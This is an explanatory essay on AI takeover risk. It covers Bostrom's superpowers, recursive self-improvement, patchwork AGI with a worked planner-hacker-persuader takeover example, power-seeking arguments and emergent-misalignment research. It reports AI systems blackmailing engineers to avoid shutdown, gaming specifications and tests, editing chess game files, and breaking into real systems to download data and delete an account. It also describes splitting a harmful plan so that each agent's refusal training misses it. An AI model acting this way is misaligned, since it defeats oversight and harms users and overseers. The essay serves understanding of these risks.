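In the book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises what each would be used for.

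| Superpower | What a system could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | stealing computers, money and infrastructure, and escaping human control |
| Technology research | building weapons, surveillance systems or spacecraft |
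| Economic productivity | earning money to spend on everything else |

A system has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. This is a much higher bar than "superhuman", so beating elite debaters in a typed chat would not be enough.

Bostrom also claims that one superpower can lead to others. For example, a system with strong AI research skills could build the social skills it lacked. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same series, describes a similar idea about forms of superintelligence. For example, a large group of small intellects and a single intellect of higher quality are each better at some tasks, but each could eventually create the other, so they have the same "indirect reach". A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* suggests that a system could also manipulate human AI researchers into helping it, or get the money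 to pay them by hacking or trading.

These routes also require some ordinary abilities. The commenter pairs money with roughly human-level social skills, because hiring people still requires them. A language model with one outstanding skill and many mediocre ones is much better placed to use these routes than Stockfish, which can't exchange its chess skill for anything.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that much greater intelligence must bring much greater power. Bostrom's evidence that it does is that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over the physical world. Davis objects that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. Human power has grown enormously in the past 20,000 years with little change in the brain, which suggests that accumulated knowledge matters a great deal. This supports Davis but is less reassuring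 about language models, because they start with much of what people have written down.

### From better research to broader skill

Leading AI companies say they are trying to build automated AI researchers, which makes intelligence amplification the superpower closest to their stated plans. The loop that Bostrom describes has three steps:

1. An AI system finds an improvement, such as faster training code, better training data or a new learning method.
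2. Its developer uses the improvement to train a successor.
3. If the successor is better at AI research, it finds the next improvement sooner.

Skills can become broader at the second step. A better training method often works for many skills, and the developer can train the successor on any tasks it chooses. A system that knew only AI research could therefore help produce one that can also hack and persuade. The original system would still be unable to do either, so it would gain power this way only if the successor pursued the same aims.

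The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a loop that runs without any human intervention. 虎嗅网's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a survey on a Chinese technology site, adds the requirement that the improved system be better at making the next improvement. A system could get better at chess or coding in every round and still not meet this requirement.

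The size of each round's gain also matters. If every round makes research 20 per cent faster, ten rounds make it about six times as fast. If the first round adds 20 per cent and each later round adds half as much as the one before, research never becomes 1.5 times as fast.

Skill at AI research may not carry over equally well to every subject. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) reviews research on human expertise and concludes that people become experts only in subjects that are predictable enough and give quick, clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get such feedback, but intelligence analysts often never find out whether they were right, and their judgements do not improve much with experience. An AI system developing its successor faces a similar problem, because it needs some way to score the successor's attempts at a skill.

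Such limits can change. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology. Developers can already get a usable score for persuasion in short conversations by asking people whether they changed their minds. But nobody can rerun a long political campaign to see what would have worked better.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI now writes most new code at two leading laboratories. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the share at Google has risen to 75 per cent from 25 per cent in October 2024. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. People at Google are still closely involved in the work. Only 11.9 per cent of code changes there involved very little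 human interaction (虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026)).

Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied their output by about four.

AI's advantage over human researchers is greatest when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

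Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers also have to think, read and plan. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated the effect with a standard economic model. If code output rises by a factor *M* and researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding, then their total output rises by

*U* = *M*^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to about 2.5 because AI may write wordier code and people may ask for code they barely need. Overall research speed rises by less than this because it also depends on computing power. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which overall speed is proportional to researchers' output to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power unchanged, a 2.8-fold gain for researchers would make research about 1.8 times as fast.

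METR, an outside group, has since examined the results of the research itself, and its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that, since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on a combined index of benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as in the previous 19 months (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

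METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must be working if overall AI progress has doubled in speed. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Overall progress depends on better methods and on more computing power for training. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If these matter equally, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast (the square of two to three). New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's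 estimate to about ten times.

In Greenblatt's formula, by contrast, researchers would have to work only about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research. The formula leaves out the separate contribution of training and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Anthropic staff have informally reported a twelvefold gain, which is close to Cotra's figure, but people often misjudge how much AI helps them. Kwa notes that software developers in an earlier METR trial thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them about 20 per cent slower.

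### What could limit the loop

If AI did 90 per cent of research work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only ten times as fast. The overall speed therefore depends heavily on the parts of research that AI does badly. The most likely of these is judging which problems and ideas are worth pursuing.

Current models are weak at finding new methods by themselves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which AI agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and their best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement. These results are early and cover only one technique. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes a system that did better by a looser standard. It chose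 a topic, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed the first round of review at a machine-learning workshop, though the workshop accepts 70 per cent of submissions.

Anthropic responds to the objection about judgement by arguing that AI could greatly speed up progress even if people kept choosing the direction. Most progress in AI, it says, comes from many small improvements, and major new ideas arrive years apart. It also argues that models' judgement is improving. The company took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models what to do next. A separate model rated the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 better than the researcher's 51 per cent of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview better 64 per cent of the time. The comparison favours the AI, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, but the increase between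 models is still informative.

Computing power is another limit. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, the atomic bomb would still have taken more than half as long, because they would have had to wait for everything else the project needed. AI researchers likewise have to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. Kwa replies that computing power is tripling every year, which in Greenblatt's formula makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year even without help from AI. Limits on chip production or electricity supply could slow that growth.

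Developers also have to check whether a proposed improvement is real. In one set of self-improvement experiments that 虎嗅网 describes, checking accounted for 75 to 94 per cent of the total cost. A system that can influence its own score may also learn to game it. EURISKO, a self-modifying program from 1981, learned to put false entries in the list that credited its rules with discoveries. This is specification gaming, and in a self-improvement loop it could spread to every later version.

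None of these limits has stopped the acceleration so far. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But 虎嗅网's September survey did not find enough public evidence that any improved system was better at making the next improvement. These findings are compatible because METR measured a whole company, in which people choose the projects and approve the results, so the loop can speed up a great deal while people remain part of it.

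That speed could be dangerous even if the loop never runs by itself. AISI warns that dual-use skills, such as those that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, could arrive before developers have tested the models or built safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

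### Drexler's AI services

In Bostrom's scenario, a single system improves itself until it can do everything. Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that AI could become equally capable as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task. Drexler gives translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and stay safe. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could keep expanding without any single system having all the skills or pursuing a goal of its own.

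In Drexler's account, recursive improvement happens across AI technology as a whole, so no single tool has to modify itself. One tool might design chips, another might write training code and a third might test the results, while people decide what to build. He therefore thinks developers can have the benefits of rapid AI progress without building a general agent, and can constrain each service by limiting its information and resources.

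Drexler says that the same services could also help malicious people or make it easier to build a dangerous agent. He says researchers need to study how to stop a collection of services from starting to behave like an agent.

Developers have only partly taken this approach. The systems that now do AI research are general models, though they often run narrower tools, as Claude did when it designed proteins.

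### General capability from cooperating specialists

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider whether a group of limited agents could together amount to an AGI, which they call a "patchwork AGI". In their example, a group of agents can produce a financial report even if no single agent could. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and another runs code to analyse them. An orchestrator agent assigns the tasks and combines the results.

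Tomašev and colleagues expect developers to move toward teams of specialised systems because using the most powerful model for every task wastes money when a cheaper specialist will do. Agents also need shared protocols, which are standard formats for finding one another, sending requests and returning results. General capability could then appear gradually as more agents connect, or suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. People could do narrow jobs that the agents can't, without setting the group's goals.

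Suppose the goal is to control a company's computers, but only an employee can unlock some of them. Three AI systems are available, each strong at one of three skills and poor at the other two.

| System | What it needs from the others | What it must pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | accurate news of what worked and what failed | one clear task at a time, with its limits and timing |
| Hacker | a target, and an employee's help where software alone cannot get in | what access it has gained and what is blocking it |
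| Persuader | whom to approach and what to ask for | whether the person agreed, and to what |

Suppose a task requires three skills, and each of three systems has a 0.9 chance of success at its own skill and a 0.1 chance at each of the others. A system working alone has a 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.01, chance of completing the task. The three together would have a 0.73 chance if they shared information perfectly. If they need four handovers, each with a 0.8 chance of conveying what matters, their chance of success falls to 0.30.

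A single system with a 0.7 chance at each skill would have a slightly better overall chance of success, 0.34, because it needs no handovers. Specialists do better than the single system only if they communicate well. If their handovers work 95 per cent of the time, their overall chance rises to 0.59. These figures assume that the steps are independent and that the systems get one attempt. A planner that detected garbled messages and requested them again would improve the odds.

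Only the planning system needs strategic awareness. The hacking system's task could look like an authorised security test, and the persuasion system's like a routine office request. Training these two systems to refuse harmful requests might fail, because neither is given enough of the plan to detect the harm. Testing the systems separately would miss the danger for the same reason. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, and watching for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They also suggest keeping markets of agents apart from the open internet and having people check outputs before they affect the real world.

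### Networks that nobody designed as a whole

The three systems in the example have a planner and a shared goal. Schneider is more concerned about networks that start with neither. Companies already connect their own search engines, email, maps and chatbots into what Schneider calls "megasystems". Larger megasystems could form when rival companies' systems interact. The "megasystem control problem" is that each company can test and correct its own products, but none has authority over the whole. Schneider compares testing products individually to studying a single bird to understand a flock.

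It may even be hard to tell what belongs to such a network. One app can pass data to several AI systems at once, and some participants may be hidden. Schneider calls this the "network identification problem". Investigators cannot easily test a system or switch it off if they don't know what it includes.

Schneider's evidence that dangerous behaviour could emerge this way is thin. It includes an OpenAI experiment in which teams of AI players learned to hoard objects in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The German petrol stations are a better example, because their pricing programs raised margins only in combination, apparently without anyone planning it. But that network could still only change prices. Interactions between systems can cause unintended harm without giving the network new skills, let alone a goal. For a network to gain new skills, information has to reach the systems that can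 use it, as it does in the planner example.

### How groups of current agents behave

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, which is an open question in AI safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked in parallel, proposing and running their own experiments and sharing their findings through a common forum. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent of it, while two human researchers closed 23 per cent in about a week.

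The agents worked for 800 hours, roughly ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing, so the comparison with people does not show how much the agents gained from sharing their findings. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Agents working together can save an idea that one of them would have discarded. This happened when copies of Claude attacked HAWK. The group had everything it needed to succeed, but it would have failed if it had accepted the first copy's rejection of the idea.

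Teams of AI systems are weak at checking one another's work. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code, including changes that Claude wrote. When the company applied this reviewer to past changes, it caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the Claude website, though engineers had missed all of them. 虎嗅网 describes a different failure in Meta-Rewarding, a training method in which a model also judges its own judgements. The judge gradually drifted towards giving high scores. Adding more agents does not fix such errors if the agents all share the same bias.

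## Would the system itself turn its skill to harm?

A system that can cause harm, alone or in a team, may have no tendency to do so. Most arguments that a capable AI system would cause harm unprompted depend on two premises from philosophy. Many narrow systems lack the properties these premises require.

### Two classic premises

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gives the example of a system whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so a more intelligent sand-counter would be better at counting sand but have no more reason to care about people.

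If the orthogonality thesis is true, nobody can assume that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and do it. Bostrom argues that this holds even if there are moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them, because a system could be excellent at planning and still lack the ability to understand those truths. But the thesis covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how often harmful goals will arise.

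The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These intermediate goals include staying in operation, keeping the same final goal and acquiring resources. Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists then. Turner and colleagues formalized the same idea in theorems about keeping options open.

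This thesis also requires the system to have a goal that extends beyond the present, enough knowledge to recognise that survival or resources would help achieve it, and some way of choosing actions on that basis.

Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess-playing robot. The robot needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it would try to acquire both. Its harmless-looking goal would then motivate it to break into computers and rob banks. Real chess engines cannot form such plans, because they consider only legal chess moves. The imagined robot is a general planner with chess as its goal. A language-model agent instructed to win at chess is much closer to that robot, and some such agents have edited the game's files.

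### Three conditions for seeking power

Carlsmith sets three conditions for the kind of system he thinks might seek power over people. It must outperform the best humans at some task that confers real power, make and carry out plans to achieve objectives, and have strategic awareness. The table applies these conditions to systems from earlier sections.

| System | Superhuman at a task that confers power? | Plans towards an objective? | Strategic awareness? |
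|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | no | yes | no |
| Calvano and colleagues' pricing program | no | no, it repeats what has paid off | no |
| AlphaFold | yes, at one part of scientific research | no | no |
| Claude Mythos 5 as an agent | perhaps, at parts of hacking | yes | to some degree |

A system that fails the three conditions could still do serious damage. Carlsmith describes one that runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. But this system is not trying to get more computers or to stop engineers from correcting it, so people can notice the problem and fix it. A system that meets the conditions might resist the fix.

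If a system meets all three and plans toward harmful objectives, Carlsmith expects it to seek power by default. He treats this as an empirical claim that could be false. For example, training might produce a grid controller that plans strategically but never considers plans for gaining power. Its model of the world would represent power as useful, but its planning would consistently leave that fact out. Carlsmith suspects this would be hard to arrange.

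### What specialisation changes

Carlsmith thinks developers could lower the risk by keeping even strategically aware systems specialised. A system that excels at cancer research but is bad at hacking, persuasion, investing and military strategy seems much less dangerous than one that is good at everything, and about as useful for curing cancer. People can predict and correct a less capable system more easily. It would also have more trouble getting and keeping power, which gives it more reason to cooperate.

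The danger also depends on whether a system's plans use its best skill. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a great hacker who writes badly is not much of a threat while trying to gain power through journalism. A new skill can change which plans are worth considering, just as someone who learns to hack into bank accounts is more likely to think of doing it.

A specialised system that meets the three conditions can still be very dangerous. Carlsmith's examples are a hacking system that copies itself onto new computers, a scientific system that designs a new virus, a system that controls automated weapons, and a skilled manipulator that swings an election.

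Commercial pressure may also discourage specialisation. Carlsmith points out that one personal assistant is easier to manage than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. Training a general model and then specialising it may be the most efficient way to automate jobs for which data is scarce, such as running a company.

### Would a savant system be bad at seizing power?

Some sceptics about AI takeover reach a reassuring conclusion similar to the one people draw from human savants, but they base it on how training works. They argue that developers remove the faults that hurt a system's performance at its main job, while other faults survive. Bobby Fischer's belief in conspiracy theories, for example, did not weaken his chess. On this view, developers are likely to produce a brilliant AI system with serious uncorrected faults (an "idiot savant", in the old term). It would be especially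 bad at taking over the world, because nobody would have trained it for that.

One reply is that developers will anyway train systems in many of the skills needed to seize power. Companies want AI that can plan strategically, find security flaws, run large organisations and influence people. Running a multinational company has far more in common with seizing power than playing chess has with judging conspiracy theories.

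The sceptics answer that people also learn all these skills, yet nobody is among the best at every one. Their opponents think AI is different, because each new general model tends to be better than the last at nearly everything. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost every task that GPT-3 had not already mastered. The sceptics respond that this may be like a child growing from 10 to 20, who also gets better at everything but then enters an adult world where people specialise.

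The two sides are closer than they seem, because a sceptic can accept that one system might surpass every human at all of these skills. The sceptic can still argue that it would face other AI systems, some of them better at each particular skill, much as a champion triathlete would lose to a relay team of the best swimmer, cyclist and runner. Those systems would protect people only if enough of them acted to stop the rogue one.

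A system could also fail at world conquest and still do a great deal of harm. If training fixes only the faults developers look for, a system may keep weaknesses that make it less capable of harm, but it may also lack restraint in situations that its safety training did not cover.

### Weak goals, short goals and costly plans

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions whether useful AI systems will have goals that make power attractive. A perfectly consistent agent would seize any opportunity that advanced its goal, but no real system is perfectly consistent. Grace imagines a housekeeping robot made of a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could reliably tidy a house without searching for new and strange ways to do so. Many buyers might prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules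 to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Short-term goals also limit a system's reasons to turn its skill to harm. Someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game should not spend the time earning money to invest in playing better chess. This answers the example of the bank-robbing robot, because the robbery makes sense only if the robot's goal lasts long enough for it to pay off.

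Grace also doubts that small errors in what a system learns to value would be catastrophic. A programmer listing human values from memory might leave out something essential, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but programs that learn faces from examples rarely omit such basic features.

Even long-term goals may not justify a takeover. Grace gives the example of wanting some good romance, which control of the universe would help her get, but only after an absurd amount of effort. Carlsmith similarly points out that most people will not devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. How much power an agent seeks therefore depends on how hard that power is to get.

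Suppose that an agent cares only about finishing its task and that a failed shortcut ruins the task. A forbidden shortcut is then the better choice only if it is more likely to succeed than the permitted methods. If those methods work 95 per cent of the time, the shortcut must work even more often. For a language model with almost no chance of beating Stockfish in a fair game, nearly any shortcut is better. If this reasoning is right, agents should misbehave most when their task is nearly impossible, which fits most of the Claude break-ins.

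Grace's broadest objection is that the argument for catastrophe would apply equally well to corporations. Their goals differ from humanity's and they can do far more than any individual, yet people have so far kept the resulting problems under some control. One could reply that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them, but Grace answers that the original argument should then include that difference. She still considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but sees no grounds for thinking it overwhelmingly likely.

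These objections count mainly against a takeover. Smaller harms need neither a lasting goal nor an interest in power, as the Claude break-ins showed.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Experiments on language models show that a system's tendencies can change a great deal while most of its skills stay the same. In 2025, Betley and colleagues took the finished GPT-4o model and trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, and fine-tuning on secure code did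 not produce it.

How often it happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives a rate of 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Training on wrong answers can also trigger misalignment, as insecure code does. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, and subtle errors had slightly more effect than obvious ones. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

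Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when the team rewarded it for wrong answers. A reward is only a number, so it gives the model no example of malice to copy. The researchers therefore took the effect as a sign that the training drew on something the model had already learned.

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that each tend to have a recognisable meaning. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found comparable features in four open models. They searched a million web documents for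 text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. On this explanation, training on bad code or bad advice makes the model act more like a kind of character from human writing, whose behaviour is not limited to code.

Other researchers attribute the effect to the intentions that the training examples imply or to the training process. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open because the experiments behind each explanation used different models and data.

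### How robust the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. In one test, models completed a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. A version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described hunting the person down with a gun.

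The researchers also tested models at intervals during training. On average, the affected models had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by the last test before broad misalignment appeared. Developers could therefore often keep most of a new skill and avoid the change in behaviour by stopping training earlier. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, had less success with different learning schedules. None of their strong runs both fitted the training examples equally well and remained better aligned overall. The two results may be compatible, since a model usually fits its examples less closely when training stops early.

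Wang and colleagues reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to realign a misaligned model. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) give some reason for caution in *An Emergent Mirage*. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found that both the effect and its reversal depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. When they controlled for answer length, the apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared.

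A single misalignment rate also does not show what kind of harm to expect. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous content. They excluded test questions from the same subject as the training data and checked whether the models had simply become less competent. Models with nearly the same overall rate often misbehaved in quite different ways. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on insecure code tended to produce attempts to gain control and privacy violations, while training on bad advice led to directly harmful recommendations.

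Most of these tests consisted only of questions, so they don't show that a model that gives malicious answers would also carry out a malicious plan. But the experiments show that developers can't assume that training a general model on a narrow skill will leave its other behaviour unchanged. A chess engine doesn't have this risk because it has no other behaviour to change.

### How far good behaviour carries over

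Anthropic has also studied whether good behaviour carries over to situations unlike the training examples. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers in tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this behaviour in Claude 4 mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, whereas the test let the model act through tools. The model apparently treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in fiction. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

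The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same approach with nearly three times as much text | about 1% |
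| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | about 1% |

No AI in the advice examples had to choose whether to misbehave, and the examples used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of similar dilemmas. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. The rate was 19 per cent when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles Anthropic had written for it.

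Training on dilemmas like those in the test mostly taught the model to pass that test and did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to notice without eliminating much of it.

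In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to the existing safety exercises also helped, even though the model did not need the tools.

Good behaviour can therefore spread to new situations, as bad behaviour can, but not to all of them. Anthropic says it has substantially improved its models' alignment since Opus 4.5, using methods that include these, yet three later models broke into real systems. Fictional blackmail scenarios and a long hacking exercise test different kinds of restraint, and doing well in the first did not ensure restraint in the second.

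### Wanting harm, disregarding it and being unable to represent it

For most narrow systems, it makes little sense to ask whether they would turn their skill to harm. A pricing program cannot represent the people it overcharges, so it cannot want to hurt them or decide to spare them. Lessons in ethics would not help, but its developers can change what they reward, and its users can limit the prices it may set.

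A system disregards harm when it can represent the harm but gives it little weight. Mythos 5 behaved this way in Anthropic's reruns. This is the best-documented kind of fault in current agents. Clear limits and better training can reduce it because the system already has the information it needs.

A system wants harm if it pursues harm as a goal, or if it pursues another goal, such as staying in operation, that it knows will require harm. The evidence for this is weaker. Fine-tuned models have written about wanting to rule the world, and others have blackmailed people in stories, but both may be playing a character whose aims disappear when the conversation ends. Nobody has shown that these models have a harmful goal that lasts from one situation to the next.

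A safety test can reveal more about a reckless system than about a strategically aware one with a harmful goal. The reckless system will often be reckless during the test too, while the strategically aware one, as Carlsmith points out, would have a reason to behave well until the test was over.

Even a system that cannot represent a test may learn to evade it. Carlsmith recounts an experiment in which the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His program measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment, so they passed and then multiplied outside it.

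## Which kinds of narrow skill carry which risks

Whether a system's skill causes harm depends partly on its disposition. The cases so far also differ in how broad the system's skills are, what its output can affect, who chose its goal, and what else would have to happen before anyone got hurt.

| Case | Breadth of skill | Effector | Who supplies the aim | Steps still missing | Ease of copying | Harm observed so far |
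|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero and KataGo | one game per network | moves on a board | developers | every step outside the game | easy for KataGo, which is open source | none |
| Petrol-pricing programs | one decision | prices at the pump | the company using them | none, for overcharging | easy, as a commercial product | higher margins where all nearby stations adopted them |
| Drug-discovery program with its objective reversed | molecule design | a list for chemists | the user | making, testing and delivering a molecule | easy for anyone with the code and data | none, as nobody made the new molecules |
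| Protein-design agents | broad, using narrow design tools | DNA orders and laboratories | the user | laboratory work and a harmful use for the protein | easy for published tools, hard for the leading models | none known |
| Mythos Preview against HAWK | broad, very strong in mathematics | a written attack | a researcher | a deployed target that is affordable to attack | trivial for the written attack | none, as nobody had deployed HAWK |
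| Persuasive chatbots | broad | people who read the replies | the operator | an audience that keeps listening | fairly easy, even with small models | changed opinions in experiments, some false claims spread by real campaigns |
| Claude and OpenAI break-ins | broad, very strong at hacking | network connections | testers, though the models chose the means | none, once a route was open | hard for outsiders without the weights | entry to real systems, downloaded user data, a deleted account |
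| AI research agents | broad, very strong at coding | code and training runs for new models | company staff | choosing projects and checking results | hard for outsiders without the weights | none directly |

Game-playing engines are the most skilled specialists, and they have harmed nobody. The clearest harm came from pricing programs and hacking agents, whose output reached people or their computers without any difficult intermediate step. Eight well-known cases cannot show how common each kind of harm is, but they fit the arithmetic of serial chains, in which skill at one step adds little if another necessary step is out of reach.

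Copying a design program or a written attack increases the number of people who might supply the other steps needed to cause harm. Once either is public, anyone who can already carry out those steps can use it, and nobody can recall it.

### The specialist confined to its domain

AlphaZero and KataGo could become dangerous only if people changed how such programs are used, for example by connecting a similar program to equipment or relying on it where an opponent could exploit its blind spots. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them at large scale or connect them to important decisions.

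The risk can be spotted early, because someone must first connect the program to other systems or decide to rely on it. Watching the program's moves would not reveal the risk, since they are the same however it is used. Organisations can keep the risk low by reviewing each new use and having people search for exploitable weaknesses before anything important depends on the program.

### The specialist whose output acts directly on the world

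Pricing programs, trading programs and self-driving cars can cause harm in normal operation, without an attacker or misuse. Their objective may leave out something people care about, or conditions may differ from those in training. Signs of a problem appear in prices, complaints and near misses, and they can come late, as the rise in German fuel margins did.

Limits on a program's output work even when nobody understands the program. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, discuss several in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute on AI as "normal technology". One is the circuit breaker, which automatically stops operations when some measure crosses a preset limit. The Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, led to new circuit breakers in financial markets.

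Introducing a system gradually also reduces risk. Self-driving cars learn from experience, like AlphaZero, which trained in a few hours, but they took over two decades to develop because companies could expand road testing only as far as was safe.

### The specialist tool in human hands

A design program or a written attack on a cipher becomes dangerous when someone with a harmful aim can complete the remaining steps. In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep The Future Human, the physicist Anthony Aguirre explains how software makes this easier. A rich person can already try to hire chemists to make a weapon, but would struggle to find a team willing to do something so clearly illegal and dangerous, whereas a program with the same skill may not need to be persuaded.

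The program's behaviour gives little warning of misuse, because the same search can be used to find a medicine or a poison. Warning signs are more likely to appear before or after the search, such as an unusual DNA order or a customer with no plausible need for access. Suppliers can screen orders and developers can check users, but developers lose much of this control when they release a model's weights, because users can usually remove the built-in safety measures.

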